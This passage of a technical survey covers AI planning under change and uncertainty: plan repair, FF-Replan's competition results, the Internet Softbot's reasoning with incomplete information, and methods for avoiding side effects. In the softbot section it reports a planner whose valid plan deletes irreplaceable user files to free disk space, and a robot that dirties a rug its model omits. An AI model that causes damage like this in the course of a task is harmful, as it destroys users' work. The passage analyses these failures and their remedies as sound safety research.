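In repairing its plans, CASPER relies on the idea that changing an old plan takes less work than making a new one. Nebel and Koehler (1995), in *Plan Reuse versus Plan Generation*, tested this idea mathematically. Let Π be a plan that solves an old problem. The new problem has the same actions but a different initial state or goal. For a number k no larger than the length of Π, they ask whether there is a plan Π′ that

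- solves the new problem, and
- keeps at least k steps of Π.

In the parcel example, the colleague shuts the door when only *go* and *drop* remain. With k = 2, the new plan must keep both steps, as *drop, open, pick, go, drop* does.

If k = 0, the old plan no longer matters and the question is whether the new problem has a solution. A method that can answer the question for every k can therefore also solve ordinary planning problems, so repair can't be easier than planning in general. Bylander had already shown that ordinary planning is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems solvable with a reasonable amount of memory. Nebel and Koehler prove that their repair problem is also PSPACE-complete, so dropping the requirement to keep old steps doesn't make the worst case any easier.

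Repairing a plan can even be harder than planning from scratch. Nebel and Koehler found restricted planning problems that a computer can solve quickly, but for which keeping a required number of the old plan's steps is NP-complete, even if the old and new goals differ by a single fact. Repair can be harder because the planner must find a plan that keeps as many steps as possible, rather than any plan that works. They therefore recommend this strict form of repair only when keeping the steps matters in itself.

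CASPER avoids the additional difficulty of keeping as much of the plan as possible, because it accepts the first combination of repairs that removes all the conflicts. The worst case still applies to CASPER, but it describes the hardest problems of a given size, and adding one picture to a week of similar pictures may be much easier.

In *Plan stability* (2006), Fox, Gerevini and colleagues compared plan repair with replanning experimentally. They adapted LPG, a planner that also improves a plan step by step, to start from an existing plan. In their tests, repair kept more of the old plan than replanning did and could produce the new plan with less computation. *HTN Plan Repair Algorithms Compared* (2025) still cites this result as a reason to study repair. The result doesn't contradict the 1995 proofs, because a method can be faster on the problems in an experiment and still have no advantage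 in the worst case.

Fox and colleagues call the similarity between the old and new plans *plan stability*. A simple measure is the number of actions that appear in only one of the two plans, with a lower number meaning greater stability. Suppose a plan schedules ten pictures and one no longer fits. Repairing the plan may move only that picture. Planning from scratch does not favor the old times, so it may move all ten even if the result is no better.

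Stability matters when people rely on the plan. A ground station has to be listening when EO-1 transmits, and operators who have checked a plan would have to recheck every part that changed. Fox and colleagues' method doesn't guarantee the most stable plan, and a stable plan may be worse than a completely different one. If a storm covers most of the targets with cloud, keeping the old schedule has little value.

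The contact that CASPER deleted on 31 January 2005 shows another weakness of repair. CASPER's model allowed the radio to be switched on only when it was off, and off only when it was on. When the operators switched the radio on by hand, this created a conflict with the next planned contact, which began by switching the radio on. CASPER removed the contact. The operators switched the radio off at the end of their session, hours before the planned contact, so the conflict would have disappeared without any repair. CASPER did not restore the contact because of the risk of adding a goal so close to its scheduled time.

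## FF-Replan: planning on a simple model and replanning on surprise

EO-1's planner predicted a single value for quantities such as free recorder space and changed the plan when the real value differed. FF-Replan treats actions with uncertain outcomes similarly, planning as if every outcome were certain and replanning when something else happens. In 2004 it won the first international competition for probabilistic planners, although most of its rivals used the probabilities that it ignored. In *FF-Replan*, Yoon, Fern and Givan (2007) concede that their approach has obvious shortcomings and hope that better planners will soon replace it.

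### Thirty attempts at every problem

In probabilistic planning, the domain model lists the possible outcomes of each action and the chance of each outcome. The organisers of the 2004 competition added probabilistic effects to PDDL. One of their test problems was a version of Blocksworld, a standard problem in which a robot hand stacks blocks. In their version, a block has a one-in-four chance of falling onto the table each time the hand tries to pick it up or put it down.

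*The First Probabilistic Track of the International Planning Competition* (Younes, Littman and colleagues, 2005) explains why planners could not just submit a finished plan for checking. The best next action may depend on how earlier ones turned out, so a single sequence may not be enough, and even a perfect planner can have bad luck. The organisers therefore used a simulation. A server sent the planner the current state, the planner returned one action, and the server drew an outcome at random and sent the new state. The main track had 20 problems, and planners had 15 minutes to attempt each one 30 times.

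The server used the same domain model as the planners and reported the complete state every time. No planner had to handle a faulty sensor or an outcome missing from the model, so the competition was an easy test of monitoring.

### Two ways to remove chance

FF-Replan passes its simplified problems to FF, a fast planner for classical problems. The version that won in 2004 simplified an action with n possible outcomes by keeping only the most probable one. The later version instead creates n separate actions, one for each outcome, and lets FF choose among them.

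| Action in the full model | Most likely outcome | All outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| pick up a block: 75% in the hand, 25% on the table | the block is always in the hand | FF chooses "in the hand" or "on the table" |
| finish boarding a plane: 5% done, 95% no change | nothing ever changes | FF chooses "done" or "no change" |

The boarding action comes from the Zeno Travel problem, where it has a small chance of success to model its unpredictable length. If FF-Replan keeps only the most likely outcome, nobody can board, and FF finds no plan. If it keeps all outcomes, FF plans as if boarding will work the first time, and FF-Replan tries again after each failure until boarding succeeds.

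The all-outcomes version can also produce a plan that relies on an action failing. Putting a block on the table normally takes two actions, picking it up and putting it down, but dropping it during the pick-up takes only one. FF may therefore choose the "on the table" outcome of the pick-up action. FF-Replan can only send the ordinary pick-up command, and three times out of four the block stays in the hand. That state is not in the plan, so FF replans.

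FF-Replan detects surprises by storing each state that the plan predicts and the action that follows it. If the server returns a stored state, the program carries out the stored action. Otherwise, it calls FF. Because the program compares complete states, even an irrelevant difference triggers replanning. The kernels of Shakey's monitor would have prevented this unnecessary replanning, but FF is so fast that it usually takes little time.

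### Which problems it solved in 2004

Yoon and his colleagues ran the all-outcomes version on the 2004 problems after the competition. The table shows how many of 30 attempts succeeded. The last column shows the average that the best possible policy would achieve. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state the agent may encounter.

| Problem | Most likely outcome | All outcomes | Best possible average |
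|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld (9 problems) | 30 on seven, 0 on two | 30 on all | 30 |
| Boxworld (5 problems) | 30 on all | 30 on all | 30 |
| Zeno Travel | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Fileworld | 14 | 29 | 30 |
| Tyres, with roadside help | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Tyres, without help | 7 | 7 | about 17 |
| Towers of Hanoise | 0 | 11 | about 19 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | 3 | 5 | about 15 |

The first two rows contain 14 of the 20 problems. In Boxworld, trucks deliver boxes, but a fifth of all drives end in the wrong city. A truck can drive on from there, just as the robot hand can pick up a fallen block again. The organisers had designed some of the other problems to defeat a replanner, and FF-Replan did much worse in a separate ranking that excluded Blocksworld and Boxworld. Younes and colleagues attribute its overall win mainly to the large share of classical problems with a little noise added. The winner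 of the separate ranking benefited from a server bug that let it perform forbidden actions in the tyre problems.

The problems in the last three rows contain dead ends. In Exploding Blocksworld, each block carries a charge that goes off with probability 0.3 when the hand puts the block down, and the explosion destroys whatever is underneath. The usual method of first spreading all the blocks on the table will probably destroy the table, which survives seven blocks with probability 0.7⁷, or about 8%. A careful planner keeps putting each block down on one that it doesn't need until the charge goes off. Yoon and colleagues write that only the all-outcomes version had any successes on this problem, but their results list three for the version that competed. Every other planner scored zero, including those that calculated with the probabilities.

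Towers of Hanoise is a version of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle in which a disk can be lost forever. The player can move one or two disks at a time. Moving two takes fewer moves, but it is riskier until the largest disk is in place and safer overall after that. A planner that switches methods at the right moment succeeds in 62% of attempts. One that always takes the fewest moves succeeds in 37%, the same rate as the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan, which succeeded in 11 of 30 attempts.

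A planner can also have a high success rate but a low score. In the second tyre problem, the driver can call for roadside help, so the goal is always reachable. Each call deducts 100 points, as many as the driver earns by arriving. Younes and colleagues calculate that a driver who takes the shortest road and calls for help after each flat loses 29 points on average, while one who collects spare tyres along the way gains almost 45.

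### The same planner in 2006

Robert Givan, one of FF-Replan's developers, organised the next competition with Blai Bonet, and FF-Replan was not an official entry. Bonet and Givan's *Results of Probabilistic Track in the 5th International Planning Competition* (2006) ranks FPG first of four planners, with successes in 54% of 4,050 attempts. Yoon and his colleagues ran both versions of FF-Replan on the same nine domains. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

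| Domain | Dead ends | All outcomes | Most likely outcome | FPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | no | 86 | 77 | 63 |
| Elevators | no | 93 | 93 | 76 |
| Random | no | 100 | 73 | 65 |
| Zeno World | no | 100 | 7 | 27 |
| Exploding Blocksworld | yes | 52 | 52 | 43 |
| Drive | yes | 71 | 0 | 56 |
| Pitchcatch | yes | 54 | 0 | 23 |
| Schedule | yes | 51 | 0 | 54 |
| Tyres | yes | 82 | 69 | 75 |

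The all-outcomes version averages about 77%, well ahead of FPG. The most-likely-outcome version, which had won two years earlier, averages 41% and would have lost to FPG, so much of the method's success depended on how it removed chance from the planning model.

More surprisingly, the all-outcomes version beat FPG on four of the five domains with dead ends. Yoon and colleagues attribute this mainly to speed, because planners that calculated with probabilities could not handle the larger problems. They also found that the new Exploding Blocksworld problems were much easier than the old one, because avoiding explosions mattered less.

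In the tyre problems, each move caused a flat with probability 0.4 and changing a tyre worked only half the time, according to *Probabilistic Relational Planning with First Order Decision Diagrams* (2014). Yoon and colleagues say that many of these problems needed no careful choice of route and that FF-Replan seemed to be lucky on the rest. But FF-Replan attempted every problem 30 times, which makes luck a weak explanation. Successful trips averaged 2.7 actions, so short routes probably account for more of the score than luck does.

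Even without dead ends, ignoring the probabilities can waste actions. In Blocksworld, the planner FOALP solved every problem with about 37 actions on average, while the all-outcomes version of FF-Replan needed 73.

### When replanning loses

Iain Little had entered his own planner, Paragraph, in the 2006 competition. It came third overall but had the best score on the tyre problems. A year later, Little and Thiebaux (2007), in *Probabilistic planning vs replanning*, asked on which problems a planner loses something important by removing chance. They called such problems "probabilistically interesting". treszkai (2018), in *Probabilistically interesting planning problems*, a blog post, summarises their conditions informally:

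- More than one path leads from the start to the goal.
- Where two of these paths separate, the agent's choice of action affects which one it takes. If only luck decides, a better planner has no advantage.
- The agent can avoid a dead end, but doing so takes some thought. In some state on the way to the goal, action a leads to the dead end with a higher probability than action b, and the goal is still possible after either one.

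The last part of the third condition matters because the all-outcomes version already avoids actions that can never lead to the goal. It requires only that some sequence of outcomes lead from the action to the goal, whether the probability of that sequence is 99% or one in a million.

Little and Thiébaux's smallest example is a climber stuck on a roof after the ladder has fallen. If the climber calls for help, somebody will certainly put the ladder back. Climbing down alone is quicker but ends in a fatal fall with probability 0.4. If the planner's model keeps only the most likely outcome of each action, climbing down looks safe, so the planner chooses it. The planner makes the same choice when the model keeps all outcomes, because it can select the one without the fall.

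A third method keeps some information about the probabilities. It also creates an action for each outcome, but charges −log p for an outcome with probability p. The costs along a plan then add up to

−log p₁ − log p₂ − … − log pₙ = −log(p₁p₂…pₙ),

so the cheapest plan is the one with the highest probability of going exactly as predicted. Climbing down costs −log 0.6, or about 0.51 with natural logarithms, while calling for help costs nothing, and the planner calls for help. The climber problem meets all three conditions and this replanner still solves it, so the conditions identify problems on which replanning can lose but don't mean that every replanner will.

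### The short road and the long road

Suppose a car has to reach a town, and each move between neighbouring stops causes a flat tyre with probability p. The short road has k moves and no spare tyres. A flat before the last move leaves the car stranded. A flat on the last move does no harm, because the car has already arrived. The first k − 1 moves must therefore go well, and the chance of success is

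(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹.

With p = 0.5 and k = 4, this is 0.5³, or 12.5%. The long road takes six moves and has a spare at every stop, so the driver can repair any flat and the car always arrives.

If FF returns a shortest plan, FF-Replan takes the short road. With p = 0.5, the two outcomes of a move are equally likely, but this doesn't matter to the all-outcomes version, which can plan four moves without a flat. A validator such as VAL would accept this plan under the simplified model.

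The −log p method also selects the short road, because it compares the most probable successful series of outcomes on each road instead of adding up the probabilities of all the series that succeed. Each series of four outcomes on the short road has a probability of 1/16, and each series of six on the long road has a probability of 1/64. But all 64 series on the long road end in the town, compared with two of the 16 on the short road.

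Half the time, the car has a flat after its first move on the short road. The execution monitor detects the flat immediately, and FF reports that no plan exists. Both are correct, but the important decision, to take the short road, came before the first move, when the monitor had nothing unexpected to detect.

The 2004 problem was less extreme, with a 15% chance of a flat on each move. Its shortest road had nine moves, for which Younes and colleagues give a success rate of 0.85⁹, or 23%. This counts a flat on the last move as a failure, although their calculation for the careful route does not. The formula above gives 0.85⁸, or 27%. FF-Replan succeeded in 7 of 30 attempts, which is consistent with either figure. A car that takes the careful route picks up spares and succeeds in just over 57% of attempts.

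### Looking ahead by simulation

Yoon and colleagues tried one remedy, called policy rollout. Before each move, the program simulates every available action several times, lets FF-Replan continue from each resulting state, and picks the action with the best average outcome. In the tyre example, most simulated trips on the short road would end with a stranded car. A prototype did significantly better than plain FF-Replan on the 2006 version of Exploding Blocksworld.

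Rollout still depends on how FF-Replan behaves after the first move. Suppose a side street connects the first stop on the long road to the short road, and taking it is the quickest way onward. FF-Replan always takes the side street in the simulations, so the long road looks dangerous too.

Hindsight optimisation instead fixes the random outcomes before planning. The program generates random numbers r₁, …, rₕ, where rₜ determines the outcome of whatever action the agent takes at step t. It makes an ordinary plan for this one possible future, records the plan's first action, and repeats the process with new numbers. In the version that Yoon and colleagues outlined in 2007, the agent then takes the action recorded most often.

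With p = 0.5, the short road works in one future out of eight, so most plans begin on the long road. With p = 0.1, the short road works in 0.9³, or 73%, of the futures. If FF returns the shortest plan for each future, most plans then begin on the short road, and the agent takes a 27% risk that it could have avoided completely.

In 2008, Yoon, Fern, Givan and Subbarao Kambhampati presented a planner that uses hindsight to estimate a value for each possible first action. If that value is the chance of success, the long road gets 100% and the short road 73%, so the planner correctly chooses the long road. This takes a lot of computation because the planner has to solve many planning problems before every move.

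Planning in hindsight can also make a route look better than it is, because each plan may use information that the agent won't have. Suppose a third road ends at two bridges, one of which will collapse under the car, and each is equally likely to be the one that does. Each sampled future specifies which bridge will collapse, so the planner always chooses the other one and the road appears completely safe. The real driver has to guess and succeeds half the time.

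### Planning for surprises before they happen

RFF, a planner by Florent Teichteil-Königsbuch, Guillaume Infantes and Ugur Kuter, won the probabilistic competition in 2008. It also uses FF on a simplified model, but does much of the replanning before the agent moves. If a Boxworld plan has ten truck journeys, and each goes to the right city with probability 0.8, the whole plan works as predicted with probability 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. RFF simulates the plan to find states that execution could reach but the plan doesn't cover, such as one with a truck in the wrong city. It uses FF to plan from each of these states and adds the results to the original plan. It repeats this until the estimated chance of reaching a state without a planned action falls below a set limit.

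For the short road, RFF would run FF from the state after a flat at the first stop. FF would find no plan, so RFF would detect the dead end while the car was still at home and could take the other road. This is an advantage over FF-Replan, but RFF is not guaranteed to find the policy with the highest chance of success.

Finding that policy requires a different calculation. Let V(s) be the highest possible chance of reaching the goal from state s. It is 1 in a goal state and 0 in a dead end. In any other state,

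V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) · V(s′),

where the sum covers every state s′ that can follow action a, and P(s′ | s, a) is its probability. On the short road with p = 0.5, a car with good tyres one move from the town has a value of 1. Two moves away, the value is 0.5 · 1 + 0.5 · 0 = 0.5, then 0.25, and 0.125 at the start. The long road has a value of 1 throughout, so V chooses it.

*Goal Probability Analysis in MDP Probabilistic Planning* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and Buffet, 2016) studies this objective because many problems contain dead ends that no policy can avoid with certainty, for example when fuel is limited. Even on the best route, the careful driver in the 2004 tyre problem had a 43% chance of failure. Analysing goal probability is difficult because the number of states can double with each fact added to the model. FF-Replan avoids this difficulty because FF only searches for one path.

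All these planners take their probabilities from the model. If someone has stolen the spare tyres along the long road, the model still gives that road a value of 1, so a planner that maximises V sends the car there. The car's real chance of arriving is 0.5⁵, or about 3%, a quarter of the chance on the short road that FF-Replan would have taken.

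## The Internet Softbot: planning without a complete list of facts

In the probabilistic competitions, planners received the complete state of the world after every action, but a program that works on a computer network has to look up most facts itself and can never look up all of them. In the early 1990s, researchers at the University of Washington built software robots, or softbots, to plan under these conditions. *Building Softbots for UNIX* (Etzioni, Lesh and Segal, 1994) describes the first one, Rodney, which issued commands to the Unix operating system. For example, a user could tell it to compress, at midnight, every file over 10 megabytes that nobody had changed for a week.

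The Internet Softbot added e-mail, file transfer and online directories. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, illustrate its main difficulty with the request "Send the budget memos to Mitchell at CMU" (Carnegie Mellon University). If its database listed one Mitchell there, a softbot using the closed-world assumption would conclude that he was the only one and send him the memos. But the database covers only a tiny part of the internet, so the right Mitchell may be missing. The softbot therefore runs `finger mitchell@cmu.edu`, which finds everyone of that name at the university, and asks the user to choose if there are several.

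If the user had left out "at CMU", the softbot might have had to search the whole internet for Mitchells. It first estimates how much work such a search would take, and if the estimate is high, it asks the user for the person's workplace, city or field of interest.

### Recording where the list is complete

If the softbot drops the closed-world assumption altogether, it can never conclude that it has printed every file in a directory, because there might always be another one it hasn't listed. In *Omnipotence Without Omniscience*, Golden, Etzioni and Weld (1994) solve this by applying the assumption only where the softbot has complete information, which they call local closed-world information, or LCW. Their planner, XII, keeps the known facts in one database and uses a second to record where the first is complete.

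The Unix command `ls -a` lists all the files in a directory. Suppose the softbot runs it in the directory /tex and finds paper.tex and proofs.tex. XII stores these two facts and adds the record

LCW(f is in /tex),

where f stands for any file. In general, LCW(φ) means that every true statement of the form φ is in the database. If XII later needs to know whether thesis.tex is in /tex, it finds no such fact, but the record covers the question, so the answer is no. For a directory that the softbot has never listed, the answer is "unknown". Without the record, XII would have to store a separate negative fact for every file that is not in /tex, and there is no limit to how many that could be.

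XII also has to update its records when files change. Suppose the softbot needs the length of every file in the directory /papers.

| Event | All files known? | All lengths known? |
|---|---|---|
| before the softbot looks | no | no |
| it runs `ls -la`, which also shows lengths | yes | yes |
| it compresses draft.tex | yes | no |
| it runs `ls -la` again | yes | yes |
| it moves old.tex to another directory | yes | yes |
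| it moves notes.tex, whose length it has not looked up, into /papers | yes | no |

Compressing a file gives it a new length that the softbot can't predict. Moving a file out does no harm, because the softbot still has the length of every remaining file. If a later step needs every length, XII treats the compression as a threat to the plan, just like an action that deletes a needed fact. It can schedule the compression before the listing or after the step that needs the lengths. For notes.tex, it can also look up the one missing length.

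The softbot itself makes all the changes in this table. If another user saves a file in /papers, XII's record becomes wrong and nothing alerts the planner. XII assumes that no one else makes such changes while it works. The softbot reduces the risk by assigning expiry times to its facts and records.

Later researchers developed other ways to reason with incomplete lists of facts. The method in *Efficient Open World Reasoning for Planning* (Babaian and Schmolze, 2006) works even when the set of objects is unknown or infinite.

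### Looking first and planning the rest later

Suppose the user wants to print every file in /papers. A classical planner would turn this request into one goal per file, but XII doesn't yet have a list of the files. It plans an `ls -a` command, runs it, adds a goal for each file it finds, and then plans the printing. Some requests don't need a list. For example, the command `chmod g+r *` makes every file in the current directory readable by a group of users, whatever the files are.

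A validator such as VAL could not check the whole printing plan in advance, because most of it doesn't exist until the softbot has run the first command. Part of the checking therefore happens during execution. If a command fails, or its result doesn't meet the goal, the planner backs up and tries another option. In the parcel example, backing up only undid a choice in the model, but the softbot may already have run some of its commands, and it can't undo a deletion. Golden and colleagues point out that the search can therefore make a solvable goal unsolvable.

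Etzioni and colleagues considered two alternatives. One was to prepare a plan for every possible result, which is difficult if the softbot has just logged in to an unfamiliar machine and could find almost any arrangement of directories. The other was to make assumptions about the missing facts and replan if those assumptions were wrong. The researchers thought this was reasonable for a file's access permissions but not for finding a file with a particular name.

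The planner also needs to distinguish observing a fact from changing it. Suppose a user wants to delete a file named core-dump, and the softbot first has to find it. If "some file has the name core-dump" were an ordinary goal, the softbot could achieve it by renaming paper.tex to core-dump, and would then delete the user's paper. Rodney's planning language therefore has a type of goal called *find-out*, which the planner must achieve without changing the fact it is trying to learn. The action descriptions also list observations separately from changes.

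A planner that doesn't record where its information is complete may waste time looking up the same thing repeatedly. Golden and colleagues tested the softbot with and without these records on two sets of problems, mostly searching for files and moving them.

| Problems | Records | Plans examined | Steps executed | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 22, of which 9 had no solution | yes | 420 | 55 | 109 |
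| | no | 3,707 | 724 | 966 |
| 14, all with solutions | yes | 373 | 55 | 94 |
| | no | 1,002 | 140 | 160 |

The difference was greatest in the first set, where some of the requests were impossible. Once the softbot has a complete list and the file it needs isn't on it, it can stop looking. Without the records, it ran many more searches and failed to finish eight of the 22 problems within the 100-second limit for each, so the table probably understates the savings.

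### A valid plan that deletes the user's work

*Find-out* goals protect files while the softbot looks for information, but many requests require it to change something. *The First Law of Robotics* (Weld and Etzioni, 1994) describes a softbot that has to bring disk use below 90%. It succeeds by deleting irreplaceable LaTeX documents without first copying them to tape.

Suppose the disk is 91% full and paper.tex takes up 2%. Deleting the file brings disk use down to 89%, so the plan is valid. A plan that copies the file to tape before deleting it is also valid, and checking whether each plan achieves the goal doesn't show which one the user would prefer.

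Weld and Etzioni took their title from Isaac Asimov's rule that a robot may not injure a human being. They propose two types of condition that users can add to every request. The stronger is *dont-disturb*. If the plan leads from the initial state s₀ through the states s₁, …, sₙ, it satisfies dont-disturb(C) when

C is true in s₀ ⟹ C is true in each of s₁, …, sₙ.

If C contains a variable, this must hold for every object that could take its place. For example,

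dont-disturb(f is on tape ∨ f exists)

allows the softbot to delete a file only if there is a copy on tape. Rodney's language already had a *hands-off* condition that could forbid deleting files, but it would have applied to files with copies too.

A *dont-disturb* condition only requires the softbot to avoid making things worse. If the condition is that nobody else can read Gore's files, and one of them is already readable, the softbot doesn't have to protect that one. This also means two such conditions can never contradict each other, since a softbot that does nothing satisfies both. *Dont-disturb* takes priority over the user's request, so if the only way to free up space is to delete valuable files, the softbot should refuse.

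### Testing each effect during the search

Before the planner adds an action to the plan, it compares each of the action's effects with each of these conditions and works out when the effect would violate that condition. Deleting paper.tex makes "paper.tex exists" false, which violates the condition if the file is not on tape. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses to a conflict.

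| Response | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| disavow | the effect was already true at the start | delete a temporary file that the softbot itself created |
| confront | the effect occurs only under certain circumstances | `mv draft.tex paper.tex` overwrites an existing paper.tex, so rename the old file first |
| evade | the planner can keep the condition true in another way | copy paper.tex to tape before deleting it |
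| refuse | otherwise | leave out the action and look for another, such as compressing a large file |

For an action with e effects and a set of conditions with c basic statements, the test takes time proportional to at most e · c, which is little work. The search may still take longer, because the conditions may rule out the shortest plans.

The conditions are described separately from the goal and the actions, like the requirements in Remote Agent's test oracle. The oracle could only report that a finished plan broke a rule, but this planner can use the rule to find a better plan. It still depends on its own model to predict what each action does. If the model's description of `mv` doesn't include the possibility of overwriting a file, the test finds no conflict and the softbot destroys the old paper.tex.

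Weld and Etzioni also assume complete information about the initial state, which the softbot doesn't have. Suppose its database doesn't contain thesis.tex, and it runs `rm *`, which deletes every file in the current directory. The definition protects only what follows from the description of the initial state, so it doesn't protect thesis.tex. Running `ls -a` first would fix this for one directory. Weld and Etzioni consider the most important open question to be how to drop the assumptions that information is complete and that only the softbot changes the world.

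### Cleaning up afterwards

Some changes are acceptable if they are temporary. To print a compressed file, the softbot has to uncompress it. The weaker condition, restore(f is compressed), requires the softbot to compress the file again by the end of the plan, unless the user asked for the file to be uncompressed.

The planner first finds a plan for the user's goal, ignoring the *restore* conditions. It then adds a cleanup goal for each condition the plan violates and tries to extend the plan to achieve these goals. If it can't achieve a cleanup goal, it drops that goal and continues with the next, because the user's request takes priority. If "plant upright" were a *restore* condition instead of part of the goal, the parcel robot would leave the fallen plant on the floor and still deliver the parcel.

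Because the planner ignores tidiness at first, it may choose an action whose mess it can't clean up, even if another action would have made none. Weld and Etzioni did not run into this problem in the cases they studied, probably because most file operations are reversible. They also discuss softbots that limit their use of valuable resources and softbots that stop people from harming themselves, though they expect users to find the second kind extremely annoying. In their article on the Internet Softbot, they describe the safety work as preliminary and not yet implemented.

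### Counting side effects

With both types of condition, the user has to say in advance what the softbot should protect. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (2022) presents faster ways to find plans that never make a given formula true. Its planner can learn which states inevitably lead to the forbidden condition, but here too someone has to write the formula in advance.

*Planning to Avoid Side Effects* (Klassen, McIlraith and colleagues, 2022) begins with a measure that needs no such list. It counts every fact the plan changes without the goal mentioning the change. The parcel plan has four of these side effects: the door is open, the robot is in B, the robot is no longer in A, and the parcel is no longer in A. If the model also had actions for going back and closing the door, the robot could avoid the first three. The fourth is unavoidable because it follows from the goal.

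An ordinary planner can minimise this number if it takes action costs into account. Klassen and colleagues extend the planning problem so that, after reaching the goal, the planner has to tick off every fact that isn't part of the goal. Ticking off an unchanged fact has cost 0 and ticking off a changed one has cost 1, so the lowest-cost plan has the fewest side effects.

This count treats a broken vase and a moved chair alike. Klassen and colleagues therefore also measure how a plan affects others who share the same surroundings. Let H be a list of possible goals, each paired with an agent that can achieve it at the start. If w(G, i) is the importance of goal G for agent i, the score of a plan is

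Σ w(G, i),

where the sum covers the pairs in H for which agent i can no longer reach G after the plan. A lower score is better.

In the main example, a robot truck leaks oil on every square it crosses, and animals can't enter oily squares. A beaver may want to reach a tree or some wood, and a raccoon may want to wash its hands in a fountain. The truck's direct route to a factory blocks all three goals. The truck can clean up to three squares, and if it chooses those squares well, it blocks only one goal.

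Klassen and colleagues tested 12 problems. The following three, two of them adapted from the planning competitions, show how the measures can disagree.

| Problem | Ordinary plan | Plan with the fewest changed facts | Plan that protects others' goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| wildlife | 17 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 13 facts changed, 3 goals blocked | 1 goal blocked |
| floortile-a | 6 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 2 facts changed, 1 goal blocked | 0 goals blocked |
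| storage-c | 14 facts changed, 2 goals blocked | 10 facts changed, 0 goals blocked | 0 goals blocked |

In the wildlife problem, changing four fewer facts didn't help either animal. In floortile-a, the plan with fewer changes blocked a goal that the ordinary plan had left open. Protecting goals directly worked better, but the planner needed 14 to 97 seconds per problem, compared with about half a second for an ordinary plan, because it also had to find a way for the other agents to reach their goals.

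An agent may still be able to reach its goal but have to change its plan. After the truck takes its careful route, the raccoon can get to the fountain, but not along the path it had planned. Klassen and colleagues' method can also protect specific plans. It regresses each goal through the agent's plan, which gives the same kind of conditions as PLANEX's kernels.

The planner can work out which goals and plans its actions would block, and find the plan that blocks the fewest. People still have to write the list H and set the weights, and the model must include facts such as which squares are oily. Klassen and colleagues warn that protecting the listed goals may lead a robot to block unlisted ones. Their method considers only what the other agents can do after the robot has finished, so it doesn't cover a raccoon that crosses the truck's path while the truck is moving.

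### Damage outside the model

Handwritten models often leave out side effects because the modeller describes only what the task needs. In *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022) expect models learned from data to differ. A learned model could contain many facts its users have never thought about, so their goals would be less likely to rule out bad changes. But a planner could at least detect those changes and try to avoid them. Klassen and colleagues also suggest that execution monitors track side effects as well as whether the plan can still reach its goal.

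None of this helps if the model doesn't describe the damage. *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World* (Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein, 2022) gives the example of a robot that pushes a box across a room as quickly as possible. Its model includes everything it needs to calculate the fastest route, but not the fact that the box makes the rug dirty. The robot therefore pushes the box over the rug, and a monitor that compares the result with the model detects no problem.

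They propose that the robot learn about such damage after it starts work. People can approve or correct its actions or demonstrate a better route, and the robot uses this feedback to estimate a penalty for each action, then replans with the penalties included. The user can set a limit, called slack, on how much worse the robot may do its main task to avoid damage. For example, if the direct route takes 10 seconds and the slack is 3 seconds, the robot can take a 12-second detour round the rug, but it crosses the rug if the detour takes 100 seconds.

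The robot can learn to avoid the rug only if its description of the room distinguishes the rug from the bare floor. Otherwise, a person can change the room, for instance by rolling up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues call this environment shaping, and it doesn't require changing the robot's model.

They limit both methods to damage that is undesirable but not catastrophic. Dirt on a rug qualifies because the owner can clean the rug and the robot can take another route next time. A softbot that learned this way might delete an irreplaceable file before it received any feedback about such files.

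## Search and household robots: objects and failures the model does not name

The Internet Softbot could list every file in a directory with one command and record that the list was complete. A robot searching a building has no such command, so it has to plan for rooms it hasn't entered and people it hasn't seen, and it needs a way to decide when to stop.

*Planning for Human-Robot Teaming in Open Worlds* (Talamadupula, Benton and colleagues, 2010) describes a robot that has to carry supplies to the end of a long hallway by a deadline. A human commander, who can only talk to it by wireless, adds that injured people may be in the rooms along the way and that the robot should report their locations. The number of victims is unknown and may be zero, so a classical planner would start with no reporting goals.

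The robot could search the whole building before planning, but it wouldn't know when it had seen everything. Preparing a plan for every possible discovery is as impractical here as it was for the softbot. Talamadupula and colleagues instead let the commander state a goal about objects that the robot may find later. For this scenario, it has four parts:

- In any room, there may be an injured person.
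- Reporting this person earns 100 points.
- The goal is optional.
- The question is settled for a room once the robot has looked there.

When the robot detects a doorway, the planner adds a room to its map and invents a victim inside it, named human!1. The planner can then plan for the robot to enter the room and look around. Once the robot has looked, the planner deletes the invented victim. If the camera has found a real one, the robot reports that person's location.

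The planner maximises the rewards of the goals it achieves, minus the penalties for goals it misses and the costs of its actions. It counts the full 100 points for every room it hasn't searched, which is optimistic. Suppose a search costs 30 points and one room in ten has a victim. The robot gains 10 points per room on average and pays 30, but the planner still sends it in. A better method would choose the searches that maximise

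E[B] − S,

where S is the cost of looking and E[B] is the expected net benefit of the best plan after the robot has looked. Talamadupula and colleagues consider this impractical, because it requires probabilities for what is in the rooms and a new planning problem for each combination of searches and findings.

They tested the planner on a Pioneer robot in three rooms. The first room contained a green box representing a victim, the second contained a blue box representing a healthy person, and the third was empty. They varied the deadline, the action costs, the reward, and whether the reporting goal was optional, which gave 16 conditions. The action costs did not affect which rooms the robot entered.

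| Deadline | Reporting goal | Rooms entered |
|---|---|---|
| 100 time units | optional, with reward | first |
| 100 | optional, no reward | none |
| 100 | compulsory | first, then no plan |
| 200 | optional, with reward | all three |
| 200 | optional, no reward | none |
| 200 | compulsory | all three |

The robot reported the green box whenever it entered the first room and never reported the blue one. In the third row, the planner had assumed there was a victim in the second room, which contained only the healthy person. The robot did not have time to look for this victim and still reach the end of the hallway. Both goals were compulsory, so no plan existed and the supplies were held up.

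Planning usually took less than a second. The experiment shows that the planner makes sensible decisions if the camera recognises coloured boxes, but gives no evidence of how well the robot would find injured people in rubble.

The goal "tidy up everything" raises the same difficulty for a household robot. The slides *What Does a Household Robot Need To Know?* restrict such goals to the objects and tables that the robot already knows. This makes the goal precise, but it also means the goal is already satisfied if the robot hasn't seen any tables.

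### Dora's assumptions

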